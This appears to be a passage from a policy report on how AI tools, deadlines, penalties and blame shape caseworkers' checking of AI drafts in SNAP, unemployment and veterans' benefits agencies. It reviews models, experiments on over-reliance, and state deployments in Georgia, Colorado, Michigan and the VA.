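cost = (1 − d)M + d[V(s) + (1 − a)φ(s)M]

The last part is there because a worker who finds an error has to redo the case. The worker and the institution then value the result differently:

Worker's utility = bp − ℓ(1 − p) − cost

Institution's utility = Bp − L(1 − p) − ξ × cost

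The worker gains b from a right result and loses ℓ from a wrong one. The institution's gain and loss, B and L, are usually larger, and it bears only a fraction ξ of the worker's effort.

For any given level of checking, the worker's utility rises or falls linearly with d, the share of cases given to the AI. If it rises, the worker does best to give the AI every case, and if it falls, none. Workers therefore form three groups: some do every case by hand, some give the AI every case and accept its drafts unchecked, and some give the AI every case and check its drafts. A small change in the AI or in a worker's skill can move the worker from one group to another.

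Real people presumably mix these approaches more. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows with the square of d, some workers use the AI for only part of their cases, but the overall pattern remains. The amount of checking can also jump if workers find almost nothing with their first bit of effort. That seems likely in a benefits office, where a caseworker has to open the file and find the right pay stub before learning anything.

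In their illustrative example, the worker is right 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. The difference between a right and a wrong result is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, which bears 0.3 of the effort. Take a worker who is bad at spotting AI errors and for whom doing a case by hand takes effort worth 2. By accepting the draft, the worker saves that effort but loses 1.4 through expected mistakes, and so gains 0.6. The institution loses 2.6 through the same mistakes and gets back 0.6 in saved effort, so it is worse off by 2 even though the worker knows exactly how accurate the AI is.

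A better AI can make this happen more often. Suppose another worker, also bad at spotting AI errors, can do a case by hand at a cost of 1. Accepting a draft would save that 1 but cost 1.4 in expected mistakes, so the worker ignores the AI and gets 75 percent of cases right. If the institution upgrades to an AI that is right 70 percent of the time, accepting a draft costs only 0.7. The worker then accepts every draft, and the share of correct results falls from 75 to 70 percent. For a colleague who was already accepting every draft, the upgrade raises that share from 65 to 70 percent.

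Getting better at checking can similarly lead a skilled worker to switch from doing cases by hand to checking drafts, even though the worker still misses enough errors to make the results worse. On the whole, though, Huang and colleagues find that the ability to check matters most. Good checkers who are slow at doing cases by hand gain the most from AI, while fast workers who check badly can do worse with it than without it.

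Huang and colleagues apply the model to one clinician diagnosing chest X-rays to show how it could use real data. A case counted as correct only if all 14 possible findings were right. The clinician got 17 of 38 cases right alone and 15 with the AI, while the AI got 14 right by itself. Using the AI cut the time per case by about a third. The two-case difference in the clinician's accuracy could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that the clinician traded accuracy for speed. The researchers say they did not intend the exercise as a test of the model.

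### Time limits and rewards for checking

Huang and colleagues also limit workers' time. Some workers who would have done their cases by hand no longer can, and those among them who are bad at checking start accepting the AI's drafts instead. The AI then lowers the quality of more workers' results. These workers are in a similar position to staff in an office with a full queue and no money to hire. The result shows how a deadline could push staff toward an AI tool they don't trust.

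Paying workers to check AI output may help. In the model, a reward worth a fifth of the cost of checking leads more workers to check and narrows the range of workers whose results the AI makes worse, but it does not help with every worker. Paying workers more for correct results also has mixed effects, and sometimes leaves the institution worse off because the institution gives up part of its own gain.

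In the benefits office with a deadline cost, a reward of $5 a check would raise the caseworker's gain to $17, just enough to cover the cost of $16.67. A check catches an error in four cases out of 100, so the office would pay $125 in rewards for each error caught. The office could also make checks quicker. A check that took seven minutes and caught as many errors would be worthwhile without any reward, so software that showed the pay stub next to each wage figure might have the same effect as the reward.

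The reward works in the model because the institution can see how hard the worker checked. A real office can record whether a caseworker opened a document, but not whether the caseworker read it. If the office rewards staff for opening documents, they have a reason to open them without reading them, as the multitask argument would predict.

### Experiments with time pressure

The formula at the start of this section implies that people will check less when time is scarcer. Researchers have tested a similar idea by giving people wrong AI advice with and without a countdown. The table draws on experiments in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) and *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026).

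| Task | People in the experiment | Outcome | No time pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, different people in each group | 316 | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best | 41 percent | 59 percent |
| Logic puzzles, same people with and without a timer | 159 | Same | 51 percent | 56 percent |
| Reasoning questions with an optional chatbot | 485 | Followed the chatbot's wrong answer after opening it | 75 percent | 72 percent |
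| Estimating the share of tumor cells in an image | 28 professionals | Replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one after wrong AI advice | 7 percent | 7 percent |

Only the first result clearly supports the prediction. Participants chose medicines for sick aliens by applying a list of rules, and the AI suggested a wrong or second-best medicine 40 percent of the time. Those under time pressure saw a timer with a recommended time of 60 seconds per puzzle. When the AI's suggestion was on the screen from the start, they took 41 seconds instead of 76 and followed many more bad suggestions.

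Yet under time pressure, the average score of people using AI hardly fell, from 0.77 to 0.74 out of 1, while the average for people working without it fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Using the AI was therefore a sensible response to the timer, even though people over-relied on it more, meaning they accepted wrong output they could have caught. A manager who looked only at average accuracy would barely notice that people had become less careful.

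In the smaller puzzle experiment, the same people worked some five-minute shifts with a timer and some without. Over-reliance was higher in the timed shifts, but the increase could be due to chance. One reason the result is unclear may be that people kept rushing after a timed shift ended, which made the two kinds of shift more alike. If caseworkers do the same, careful checking may not return right away when an office relaxes a deadline.

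Shaw and Nave asked people questions that have a tempting wrong answer and let them consult a chatbot set up to be wrong about half the time. A 30-second limit did not make people more likely to follow its wrong answers, but those who opened the chatbot without a time limit already followed three-quarters of them, so there was little checking for a limit to reduce. The limit did make people less likely to follow the chatbot's correct answers, and accuracy on all questions where the chatbot was available fell from 52 to 39 percent. Some of that drop may come from people who ran out of time, since the researchers counted those answers as wrong.

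Rosbach and colleagues studied professionals, mostly pathologists with more than 15 years of experience. Each judged the share of tumor cells in 20 images without AI, then with AI at least two weeks later, with a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The researchers counted a judgment as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the minimum for a certain DNA test. The AI led the professionals to replace a correct judgment with a wrong one in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it.

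With so few cases, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Some professionals might also have changed their minds without the AI. On a more sensitive measure, which ran from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (fully adopting its estimate), reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. In cases where the AI made people's estimates worse, those estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. But the AI improved estimates overall, and more experienced people relied on it less.

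Time pressure can even make people rely on AI less. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and others in which people answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Giving them less time for this last step usually made them rely on the AI less.

As with refusals and approvals, time pressure may favor whichever answer takes less work, which would explain most of these results. It is easiest for staff to accept the AI's answer when it is already on the screen, and to keep their own when they have already reached one. If time pressure does work this way, deadlines would be riskiest with AI tools that fill in a case before the caseworker has read it.

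In the larger puzzle experiment, asking people to answer first reduced over-reliance under time pressure from 59 to 44 percent, but it added 14 seconds to each puzzle, an increase of about a third. An office that is already behind may not be able to spare the time.

### Experiments with money at stake

Deadlines may make checking harder, but penalties for errors should give staff more reason to do it. In another experiment by Shaw and Nave, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent for people without payment or feedback. They also followed more of its correct answers, so they were telling good advice from bad rather than simply becoming suspicious.

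Still, they accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, so a penalty may do much less where feedback is slow or absent. In benefits offices, a caseworker may never learn that a decision was wrong, and a state learns its error rate months after the year ends.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people asked for AI advice less often when money depended on their answers. In another experiment, 853 people saw the advice whether or not they wanted it. Having money at stake made them more likely to override the advice, which improved their accuracy, but it didn't make them more willing to admit that they didn't know. In a benefits office, admitting this might mean asking a supervisor or calling the applicant.

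These experiments give some support to both sides of the formula. People override bad advice more often when accuracy is rewarded, and in some settings they follow it more often when time is short. But the sizes of these effects are a poor guide to what an office should expect, because the AI in the experiments was wrong far more often than any agency should tolerate, which frequently reminded people to be careful. A caseworker who has seen 50 good drafts in a row may check the next one less carefully.

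Checking is also harder in an office. The puzzle players had everything they needed on the screen, while a caseworker who doubts a wage figure may have to call an employer. The puzzle sessions typically took less than 40 minutes, so they can't show how much people check after six months.

Workplace pressure is different too. Rosbach and colleagues point out that in hospitals it usually comes from the number of cases rather than a countdown. A caseworker with a long queue can put off difficult files or ask an applicant for another document, which the participants could not do. But caseworkers have training, and their mistakes affect real families, so they may check more than someone paid $7 to solve puzzles. To find out which of these differences matters most, researchers would have to vary deadlines and error penalties in real offices and record how many wrong drafts staff accept.

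### Who gets blamed

In the example at the start of this section, an uncaught error costs the decider $300 whether or not the AI suggested it. But a caseworker who followed the software may get less of the blame. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, finds evidence from Kentucky bail decisions that this difference in blame matters.

Kentucky judges could already see a score that predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. In June 2011, the state began recommending, based on the score, that judges not require money bail from people at low or moderate risk. The state did not change how it calculated the risk. If judges used the algorithm only for information, the recommendation should have made no difference to their decisions.

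Decisions without money bail became 50 percent more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to high-risk ones. But the new policy also required judges to consider the risk scores, which Albright estimates they had been using in only about 80 percent of cases. After accounting for this change, she finds that the recommendation itself made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common for defendants just below the high-risk cutoff.

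She also looked at people charged with minor offenses who had no risk factors. Judges could learn nothing from the score that they couldn't see for themselves, yet the share of these people who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright argues that a judge who releases someone against advice takes all the blame if that person commits a crime, while a judge who follows a recommendation shares the blame with whoever designed it. She did not measure blame, however, and judges may also have treated the recommendation as an instruction from the state or found it easier to follow. In all of these explanations, a recommendation can change decisions without giving the decision-maker new information.

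If a caseworker who follows a wrong AI draft gets only half the blame, the error costs them $150 instead of $300. Checking then saves $6 but costs $6.67, so the caseworker stops checking even without a deadline. If a mistaken override still costs the full $300, the caseworker does better to follow the draft unless it is more than two-thirds likely to be wrong, and so would sign even when 60 percent sure that the AI has made a mistake.

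Kentucky's recommendations made leniency safer for judges. A benefits tool that only warns of possible overpayments could make leniency riskier for caseworkers, because anyone who wrongly approves a flagged case has ignored a warning. They can follow the warning by asking for more proof or refusing the case. Albright cites a study by Hausman in which US immigration authorities released half as many people after their software stopped recommending release, although the software's risk predictions changed at the same time.

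Recommendations don't always have this much influence. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a researcher's account of interviews with 23 judges and other court staff in a state that had introduced a tool to predict reoffending. The judges routinely ignored the tool and called it "useless" and "a waste of time," and some people didn't know that their courts were supposed to be using it. Interviews are weaker evidence than records of decisions, since people may not notice or admit that a score has influenced them.

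Overriding an AI does not show that someone has checked it well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overruled it, 90 percent of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had overruled it at random.

In the numerical example, checking never did any harm. Suppose instead that the caseworker also wrongly changes 2 percent of correct drafts. If the AI errs in 5 percent of cases, checking still helps, because it lowers the share of wrong decisions to 2.9 percent. If the AI errs in only 1 percent of cases, checking raises that share to 2.2 percent, more than twice what it would be if the caseworker accepted every draft.

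## How much a more accurate AI changes the result

An almost perfect AI hardly needs checking, which is the best argument against the claim that the deploying organization's incentives matter more than the quality of the model. Two recent trials with benefits workers help test that argument. In Los Angeles, researchers varied how often a chatbot was right, and caseworkers did much better with the accurate versions. In Colorado, an AI tool made almost no difference to unemployment adjudicators, whose unaided work in the trial was already better than what their agency had previously sent out.

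### A chatbot with adjustable accuracy

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers on SNAP rules. The caseworkers worked at nonprofits that help people apply for benefits, so unlike state staff they did not decide cases. They averaged about four years of experience.

The researchers first built a bank of 770 multiple-choice questions on California's SNAP rules. They had an AI model write questions about mistakes common in quality control records, and two quality control experts confirmed each answer. One question is whether a client can deduct the cost of traveling to a medical appointment, which depends on whether the client is elderly or disabled.

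Each caseworker answered 45 questions drawn from a set of 89. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggested answer to each one. The suggestions came from real AI models, but the researchers picked them in advance, mixing right and wrong answers so that the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53 to 100 percent.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' accuracy |
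|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49 percent |
| 53 to 73 percent | 26 | 57 percent |
| 80 to 93 percent | 17 | 73 percent |
| 96 to 100 percent | 51 | 76 percent |

The best chatbots raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 points. Replacing a weak chatbot with a middling one added 16 points, but replacing the middling one with a nearly perfect one added only 3.

Caseworkers' accuracy began to lag behind the chatbot's once the chatbot was right about 80 percent of the time, and the gap was widest above 90 percent. On hard questions, a chatbot that was always right raised caseworkers' accuracy from 22 to 65 percent, so they still got about a third of these questions wrong with the right answer on the screen.

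Gosciak and colleagues attribute this to a lack of trust. Caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its true accuracy (correlation 0.04), and they agreed with good chatbots about as often as with bad ones. This doesn't support the idea that people check a better AI less, but 45 questions may be too few for caseworkers to learn how often a chatbot is wrong. The researchers had asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so they could check a suggestion only against what they already knew.

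### When the chatbot was wrong

For 35 of the questions, at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. The table shows how often caseworkers answered these questions correctly.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 easy | 75 percent | 85 percent | 30 percent |
| 11 medium | 54 percent | 79 percent | 22 percent |
| 20 hard | 22 percent | 68 percent | 13 percent |

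Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, which most caseworkers could have answered correctly on their own. Four questions are too few to measure the effect precisely, but accuracy also fell a lot on medium questions.

These figures also show how accurate a chatbot has to be before it helps. If it is right with probability a, a caseworker's accuracy is

a × (accuracy with a correct suggestion) + (1 − a) × (accuracy with a wrong suggestion)

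Staff answer 75 percent of easy questions correctly without help, and the chatbot improves on that only if it is right more than about 81 percent of the time. On medium questions it has to be right about 56 percent of the time, and on hard ones only 17 percent. A mediocre chatbot can therefore help staff with obscure rules but make their answers about everyday ones worse. An organization that can't get a better model can still improve results by telling staff which questions to ask it.

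The experiment grew out of a real chatbot made by Nava, a company that builds software for government programs. It got 85 percent of the 89 questions right when it could choose from a list of answers, and 76 percent when it could not. It ran on models such as GPT-4o. Newer models are much more capable, so an agency could probably now get a chatbot accurate enough to be on the flat part of the curve. But in August 2026, the New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) reported that some states' public SNAP chatbots still struggled with nuanced eligibility questions and performed inconsistently in Spanish.

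State eligibility workers would probably gain less than 27 points, because they have more training in SNAP and would do better unaided. The test also favored the AI, because it used only questions that AI models had answered correctly and caseworkers didn't have to spend time writing prompts.

Gosciak and colleagues suggest building trust by quoting the relevant policy next to each answer, so that caseworkers can verify it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of 46 physicians, suggests that citations could also lead people to accept wrong answers. AI help raised the physicians' accuracy from 71 to 83 percent overall. When the AI was right and they had been wrong, they switched to its answer 34 percent of the time without a supporting citation and 77 percent with one. But when the AI was wrong and they had been right, they kept their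 own answer 92 percent of the time without a supporting citation and only 35 percent with one. The physicians themselves judged which citations were supportive, so part of the difference may come from how convincing they already found the answer.

### Fourteen weeks in real offices

Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, describe a 14-week pilot of Nava's chatbot with 61 caseworkers at six organizations in Los Angeles County. About 65 percent of the caseworkers used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week. Use fell over time. Even a very accurate chatbot can't change many decisions if staff consult it once a week.

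Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) gives some reasons caseworkers didn't use the chatbot more. Some forgot about it because they rarely needed it. Others felt they already knew the answer, preferred official websites or worried that its rules were out of date. The chatbot also couldn't list nearby shelters or hotlines. A more accurate model would fix few of these problems.

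Heavy users emerged at sites with active training, regular encouragement from managers and support from colleagues. That fits the view that the organization matters more than the model, but the pilot did not assign this support at random, so the sites that offered it may already have had keener staff.

### Colorado's adjudicators

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested a different kind of tool at Colorado's unemployment agency. The tool suggested topics, such as an accusation of falling asleep on a night shift, for an adjudicator's follow-up questions to the worker or employer. It then drafted the questions for the adjudicator to edit.

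Eight adjudicators worked through 200 past claims, alternating weeks with and without the tool. Each claim went to four of them, two with the tool and two without, for a total of 788 drafts. Six reviewers from the agency's quality team and senior management then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them.

The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance, and reviewers showed no clear preference for drafts written with it. But all eight adjudicators called it useful, and half thought it saved them time. It helped them finish simple claims faster, but the time they spent editing complex ones cancelled the gain.

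Reviewers also compared new drafts with the questions the agency had actually sent when it first handled the claims.

| New draft | Comparisons | Preferred the new draft | Preferred the historical one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, unedited | 90 | 54 percent | 31 percent |
| Adjudicator in the trial, without AI | 105 | 56 percent | 26 percent |

A vendor could use the first row to argue that its AI outperforms the agency, although with only 90 comparisons the result could be due to chance. The second row's result is much less likely to be due to chance, and it shows that people could beat the historical drafts without AI. When reviewers compared the model's unedited drafts directly with those of unaided adjudicators, they favored the adjudicators' drafts.

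Magesh and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why the historical drafts were worse. The adjudicators in the trial may have been unusually skilled, since the agency chose them partly on interest and managers' recommendations. They also faced no backlog pressure and saw each claim's details in one place. Finally, they may have taken more care because they knew they were being studied. Since the backlog is only one possible cause, the comparison doesn't establish that an agency would gain more from giving staff time than from giving them AI.

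The trial can't show which explanation is right. If skill explains the result, incentives had nothing to do with it. The second explanation would support giving staff more time, but it could also mean that they needed better software. The third suggests that staff do better work when they expect someone to check it, which should interest anyone who sets penalties. An agency could get that effect by reviewing more cases, with or without AI.

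The trial also does not rule out that a better model would have helped. Claims data could not leave the agency's systems, so the researchers used a version of LLaMA-3 8B, a small open model that was already well behind the best models when the trial's results came out. Adjudicators left only 22 percent of its drafts unchanged, and their edits improved the drafts. A stronger model's drafts might need less editing and so save time.

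The benefit also varied between adjudicators. Two of them said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with it. Their drafts were worse than their colleagues' without the tool, but as good with it. Two people are not much evidence, but Magesh and colleagues reasonably suggest that such a tool could help most when an agency has to hire many inexperienced staff at once.

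### Changing what people earn

Neither trial changed the penalties the organization faced for late or wrong decisions. In Los Angeles the researchers varied the AI's accuracy, and in Colorado they varied whether adjudicators had the AI. Other experiments have varied rewards, but for individuals rather than organizations.

In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 843 people were given hard questions about films. The experiment varied whether they could consult a chatbot that was nearly always wrong, and whether they gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

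| | No money at stake | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 28 percent right | 27 percent right |
| Bad chatbot available | 11 percent right | 16 percent right |

The chatbot lowered people's scores by 17 points. The ten-cent penalty restored only 5 of them, while removing the chatbot would have restored all 17. The AI's quality mattered more than the penalty in this experiment, but ten cents is a small penalty, and no agency would knowingly use a chatbot that bad.

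Researchers disagree about how well bonuses improve people's use of AI, even when the AI is better. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that a bonus for accuracy neither significantly improved raters' accuracy nor reduced their over-reliance on the AI. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) asked 180 people to identify distorted images and paid some of them extra for solving an image correctly themselves instead of accepting the AI's answer. When the bonus applied only to images on which the AI was unsure, people over-relied on it less and got better results. When the bonus applied to every image, some people pursued it at the expense of accuracy, so what a bonus rewards may matter more than its size.

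To save effort, workers in Huang and colleagues' model sometimes accept the answers of an AI that is less accurate than they are. Holstein and colleagues derive a rule for when accepting pays:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

P_AI is the chance that the AI is right, and P_H is the chance that the person would be right. λ is the cost of the person's effort, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one.

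Suppose a caseworker is right 90 percent of the time, doing a case by hand costs $6 of effort, and the reward and penalty add up to $300. The caseworker will accept the answers of any AI that is right at least 88 percent of the time. If the reward and penalty add up to only $60, that minimum falls to 80 percent.

Under this rule, penalties affect the choice only when the AI is less accurate than the caseworker. Once the AI is more accurate, the caseworker should accept its answers whatever the penalty. This is a strong argument that model quality matters, but the rule leaves out the option of checking the AI's answer, which can catch mistakes even when the AI is more accurate than the person checking it.

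### A trial that varies both

The invented example from the discussion of checking shows why a trial should vary both the model and the penalties. The table gives the share of wrong decisions in that example, with and without a $1 penalty for each extra minute spent on a case.

| | AI wrong in 5 percent of cases | AI wrong in 1 percent of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline penalty | 5 percent | 1 percent |
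| No deadline penalty | 1 percent | 1 percent |

If researchers compared the two AIs in an office with the deadline penalty, the better one would cut wrong decisions by four points, and model quality would look decisive. In an office without the penalty, the better AI would make no difference. Removing the penalty likewise helps a lot with the weaker AI but not at all with the better one. An experiment that varies only the AI or only the penalty could therefore show a large effect or none, depending on the other factor.

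For a better test, a state's own eligibility workers could decide past cases for which investigators had already established the right answer. The investigators would need to check refusals as thoroughly as payments. Researchers would randomly assign each team a weaker or stronger AI, and penalties that favor either speed or accuracy. They should assign whole teams because penalties on an organization reach caseworkers mainly through their managers. Those managers should be free to set quotas and choose which cases get a second look. If every team had to follow the same procedure, the trial would remove most of the organization's influence.

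Some teams under each set of penalties should work without AI. Colorado's results would have been misleading without such teams, because the model's drafts would have looked like a clear improvement on normal work.

Researchers could then estimate

share of wrong decisions = b₀ + b₁M + b₂P + b₃MP

M is 1 for teams with the stronger AI and 0 for teams with the weaker one. P is 1 for teams whose penalties favor accuracy and 0 for teams whose penalties favor speed. b₁ is the effect of the stronger AI when penalties favor speed, and b₂ is the effect of penalties that favor accuracy when the AI is the weaker one. b₃ is the difference between the effect of making both changes and the sum of b₁ and b₂. If model quality matters more than incentives, b₁ should be the larger reduction; if incentives matter more, b₂ should be. In the invented example, b₁ and b₂ are both −4 points and b₃ is +4, because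 either change alone prevents all the errors that the two together would prevent.

Whether improving the AI or changing the penalties has more effect also depends on how big each change is. Researchers could compare the two more fairly by working out how many errors each change prevents per dollar the agency spends on it.

The most revealing addition would be a third set of penalties that punishes payment errors but not wrongful denials, as SNAP does. If model quality matters more than incentives, a better AI should reduce wrongful denials under these penalties too, because it gets more cases right. If incentives matter more, managers will use the better AI to check payments, and wrongful denials will hardly fall.

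Such a trial would need about 3,800 decisions in each of its four main groups to reliably tell an error rate of 3 percent from one of 2 percent. Colorado's eight adjudicators, who handled about ten claims a week each, would need more than three and a half years to make that many decisions. Two hundred caseworkers working at the same pace could do it in about eight weeks, or somewhat longer because members of the same team tend to make similar mistakes. Researchers could get results sooner by planting extra errors in the AI's drafts, but frequent errors would make staff more alert.

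Simulations are cheaper than trials with real staff, but they have to assume how people will behave. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) estimates that choosing cases for review by risk score alone costs about seven times as much as also using AI to flag specific errors, assuming that reviewers correct 80 percent of the real errors the AI shows them. Penalties could change that share, and only a trial can show by how much.

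## Which AI tools each penalty leads agencies to buy

Before caseworkers use an AI tool, managers decide what it is for, which cases it handles and how they will judge it. Penalties can affect all three decisions. An agency under pressure over late cases has a reason to buy software that processes them faster, while one facing a bill for payment errors has a reason to buy software that rechecks cases before payment. Georgia has faced both problems within a few years.

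### Georgia's late cases

In November 2023, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service (2023) wrote that Georgia was "severely out of compliance" with SNAP's deadlines. By USDA's estimate, the state had processed 84.9 percent of applications on time in the first half of the year, against a target of 95 percent. The letter gave Georgia 30 days to submit a plan. The state would then have to report its on-time rate every month and raise it by at least five percentage points every six months, but the letter set no target for accuracy.

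Georgia responded by proposing AI to help caseworkers, and USDA approved the proposal, according to Route Fifty's *AI could help clear food stamp backlogs plaguing some states*. Before the letter, the Georgia Department of Human Services had already asked for permission to use more software robots, automate renewal interviews and renew some households automatically. A state spokesperson told 11Alive that federal regulators were "willfully holding up" the state's attempts to speed up cases. Officials and reporters also used the term "AI" for some simpler tools. Under definitions that the USDA Food and Nutrition Service (2025) later published, a robot that follows fixed rules is not AI.

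Georgia's main renewal robot, RenewalBOT, dates from 2020, when the state wanted help with an earlier backlog. It prepares cases for a worker to decide. Wroblewska, Kessler and colleagues studied it for USDA in *Analysis of Robotic Process Automation in Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2023). Six months after its launch, the robot was handling nearly three-quarters of the renewals that didn't need an interview.

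The researchers found that cases that went through the robot took four to eight days longer to decide than other cases. Workers may have been double-checking its work, and the pandemic had left the agency short of staff. The time staff spent on each case would have been a better test, because Georgia had bought the robot to save staff time, but the state did not record it. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Analysis of Robotic Process Automation (RPA) in Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)*, a summary of the study, reports that the robot may have been associated with fewer payment errors.

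qBotica, a company that advertises its work on Georgia's robots, describes the state's problem as slow renewals with "associated fines, funding cuts for delays in processing." It also describes robots that approve people when appropriate and involve a person only for exceptions. In Wroblewska and colleagues' account, a worker decides every case. Unless Georgia changed the process, a buyer in another state who relied on the sales page would have the wrong idea of how much human checking went on.

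### What happened after the letter

Georgia's timeliness had fallen to 69.75 percent by December 2023, WSB-TV reported, and officials blamed a shortage of staff. They trained 255 case managers to work on renewals and planned to move some back to new applications once the renewal backlog had shrunk. By June 2024, only 39 renewals were overdue, compared with 23,195 new applications, according to WSB-TV (2024).

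The table shows Georgia's results for the next two fiscal years. The 2024 timeliness figures come from the USDA Food and Nutrition Service, and the 2025 figures come from the USDA Food and Nutrition Administration's *Fiscal Year 2025 Application Processing Timeliness* and *Fiscal Year 2025 Recertification Processing Timeliness*. The error rates come from a federal list, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025), and from the Georgia Department of Human Services' *Georgia's Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Payment Error Rate Corrective Action Plan* (2026).

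| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New applications on time | 67.2 percent | 61.2 percent |
| Renewals on time | 70.4 percent | 89.4 percent |
| Payment error rate | 15.7 percent | 15.2 percent |

Gaining five points every six months, Georgia should have been close to 95 percent for new applications within about a year. Instead, its rate for fiscal 2025 was the lowest of any state. The drop from 84.9 percent somewhat exaggerates the decline, because that figure was the top of a statistical range and because approving old applications lowers the rate while a backlog clears. Georgia also had problems that robots could not fix. Only 40 percent of its caseworkers have more than two years' experience, down from 80 percent before the pandemic. KFF Health News' *Georgia's Work Requirement Slows Processing of Applications for Medicaid, Food Stamps* also points to the state's new work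 requirement for Medicaid as a cause.

USDA's letter was about new applications, but Georgia mostly improved its renewals, probably because renewals without an interview are the part of the job that a rule-following robot can do. Deadline pressure helps explain why Georgia wanted speed, but the technology's limits seem to have mattered as much in determining which work it automated.

The clearest loss of accuracy came from a simplified renewal form rather than from software. Georgia introduced the form, called the periodic report, at the end of 2023. It was easier for recipients to fill in and for staff to process, but staff accepted incomplete forms as complete, and the form became the state's leading source of payment errors. Georgia is now abandoning it and expects this to lower its error rate by three to four percentage points.

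That estimate may be too high. The Democratic Party of Georgia's *State falls significantly short of metrics for providing Georgians on-time, accurate benefits* quotes figures that USDA sent to the governor in February 2024. They already put the error rate at about 15 percent, before the new form could have had much effect. If the form added several points, other errors must have fallen by about as much.

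### Faster decisions for veterans

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) faces more political than financial pressure. It counts a disability claim as backlogged after 125 days, and its officials have to explain their progress to Congress. MeriTalk reports that the average claim time fell from 141.5 to 80.7 days after January 2025, and that officials credit this partly to automation. The average later fell to about 77 days, according to U.S. Medicine.

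VA's main tool for this, Automated Decision Support, finds evidence for the employee who rates a claim. VA first used the tool for illnesses it presumes military service caused and has since extended it to more than 170 diagnostic codes. Another system writes the rating decision, the award and the letter for survivors' claims after a service-connected death, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026).

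VA and its critics disagree about what happened to accuracy. VA says it has risen to 94.02 percent, the best 12-month figure in two years. Critics can point to a 2023 inspector general's report, quoted by The War Horse, which found that Automated Decision Support missed relevant information and "identified false evidence," leading to wrong decisions. The report covers an early version of the tool, so both sides could be right. GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* gives the total for fiscal 2025 as 3 million claims. Even at VA's own accuracy rate, about 180,000 claims in a year that size would have errors.

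Automation may not have caused the shorter average processing time, since staffing changes or an easier mix of claims could also have reduced it. A fair test would compare similar claims processed with and without the tool, and check both groups for errors.

Average claim time also does not measure harm to veterans who already have benefits. In August 2026, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* found that staff did not always follow the law on due process when they reduced or ended payments. The inspector general did not blame automation. An agency could halve its average claim time without fixing this problem.

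### Reading cases before the money goes out

Michigan was also missing its SNAP deadlines when it bought its AI case reader. It processed 76.6 percent of applications on time in fiscal 2025, far below the federal target. Yet Michigan Advance reports that the department justified the tool by citing the 2025 law's penalty for payment errors. The state's error rate was just below the top cost-sharing band, so the department had good reason to care more about errors than about deadlines.

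Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, said that staff could review only a small number of cases by hand. The tool can scan every case and pick out the most likely errors. He said that one- and two-person households have the most errors, while larger households have the biggest ones. A state that wants to lower its payment error rate would therefore review larger households first, even though that leaves more small errors uncorrected.

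Knezek also said that the tool could target cases "most likely for fraud." The payment error rate does not measure fraud, and agencies cause many of the errors themselves. *SNAP Recommendations* (Lim, 2026), a letter from a state legislator, reports that in Georgia's quality control sample, the agency caused 93 percent of errors in the shelter deduction and about half of those in wages. Michigan's officials have particular reason not to confuse errors with fraud, given the state's earlier fraud system.

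Georgia has also turned to accuracy tools, although it still had the worst record of any state for processing applications on time when it started buying them. Since April 2025, it has run an AI-supported statistical model every month to find suspicious cases, such as households whose expenses exceed their income. In January 2026, it added a screen where caseworkers must review warning signs before authorizing a case. In June, it began testing an assistant that points out discrepancies for caseworkers to raise in interviews.

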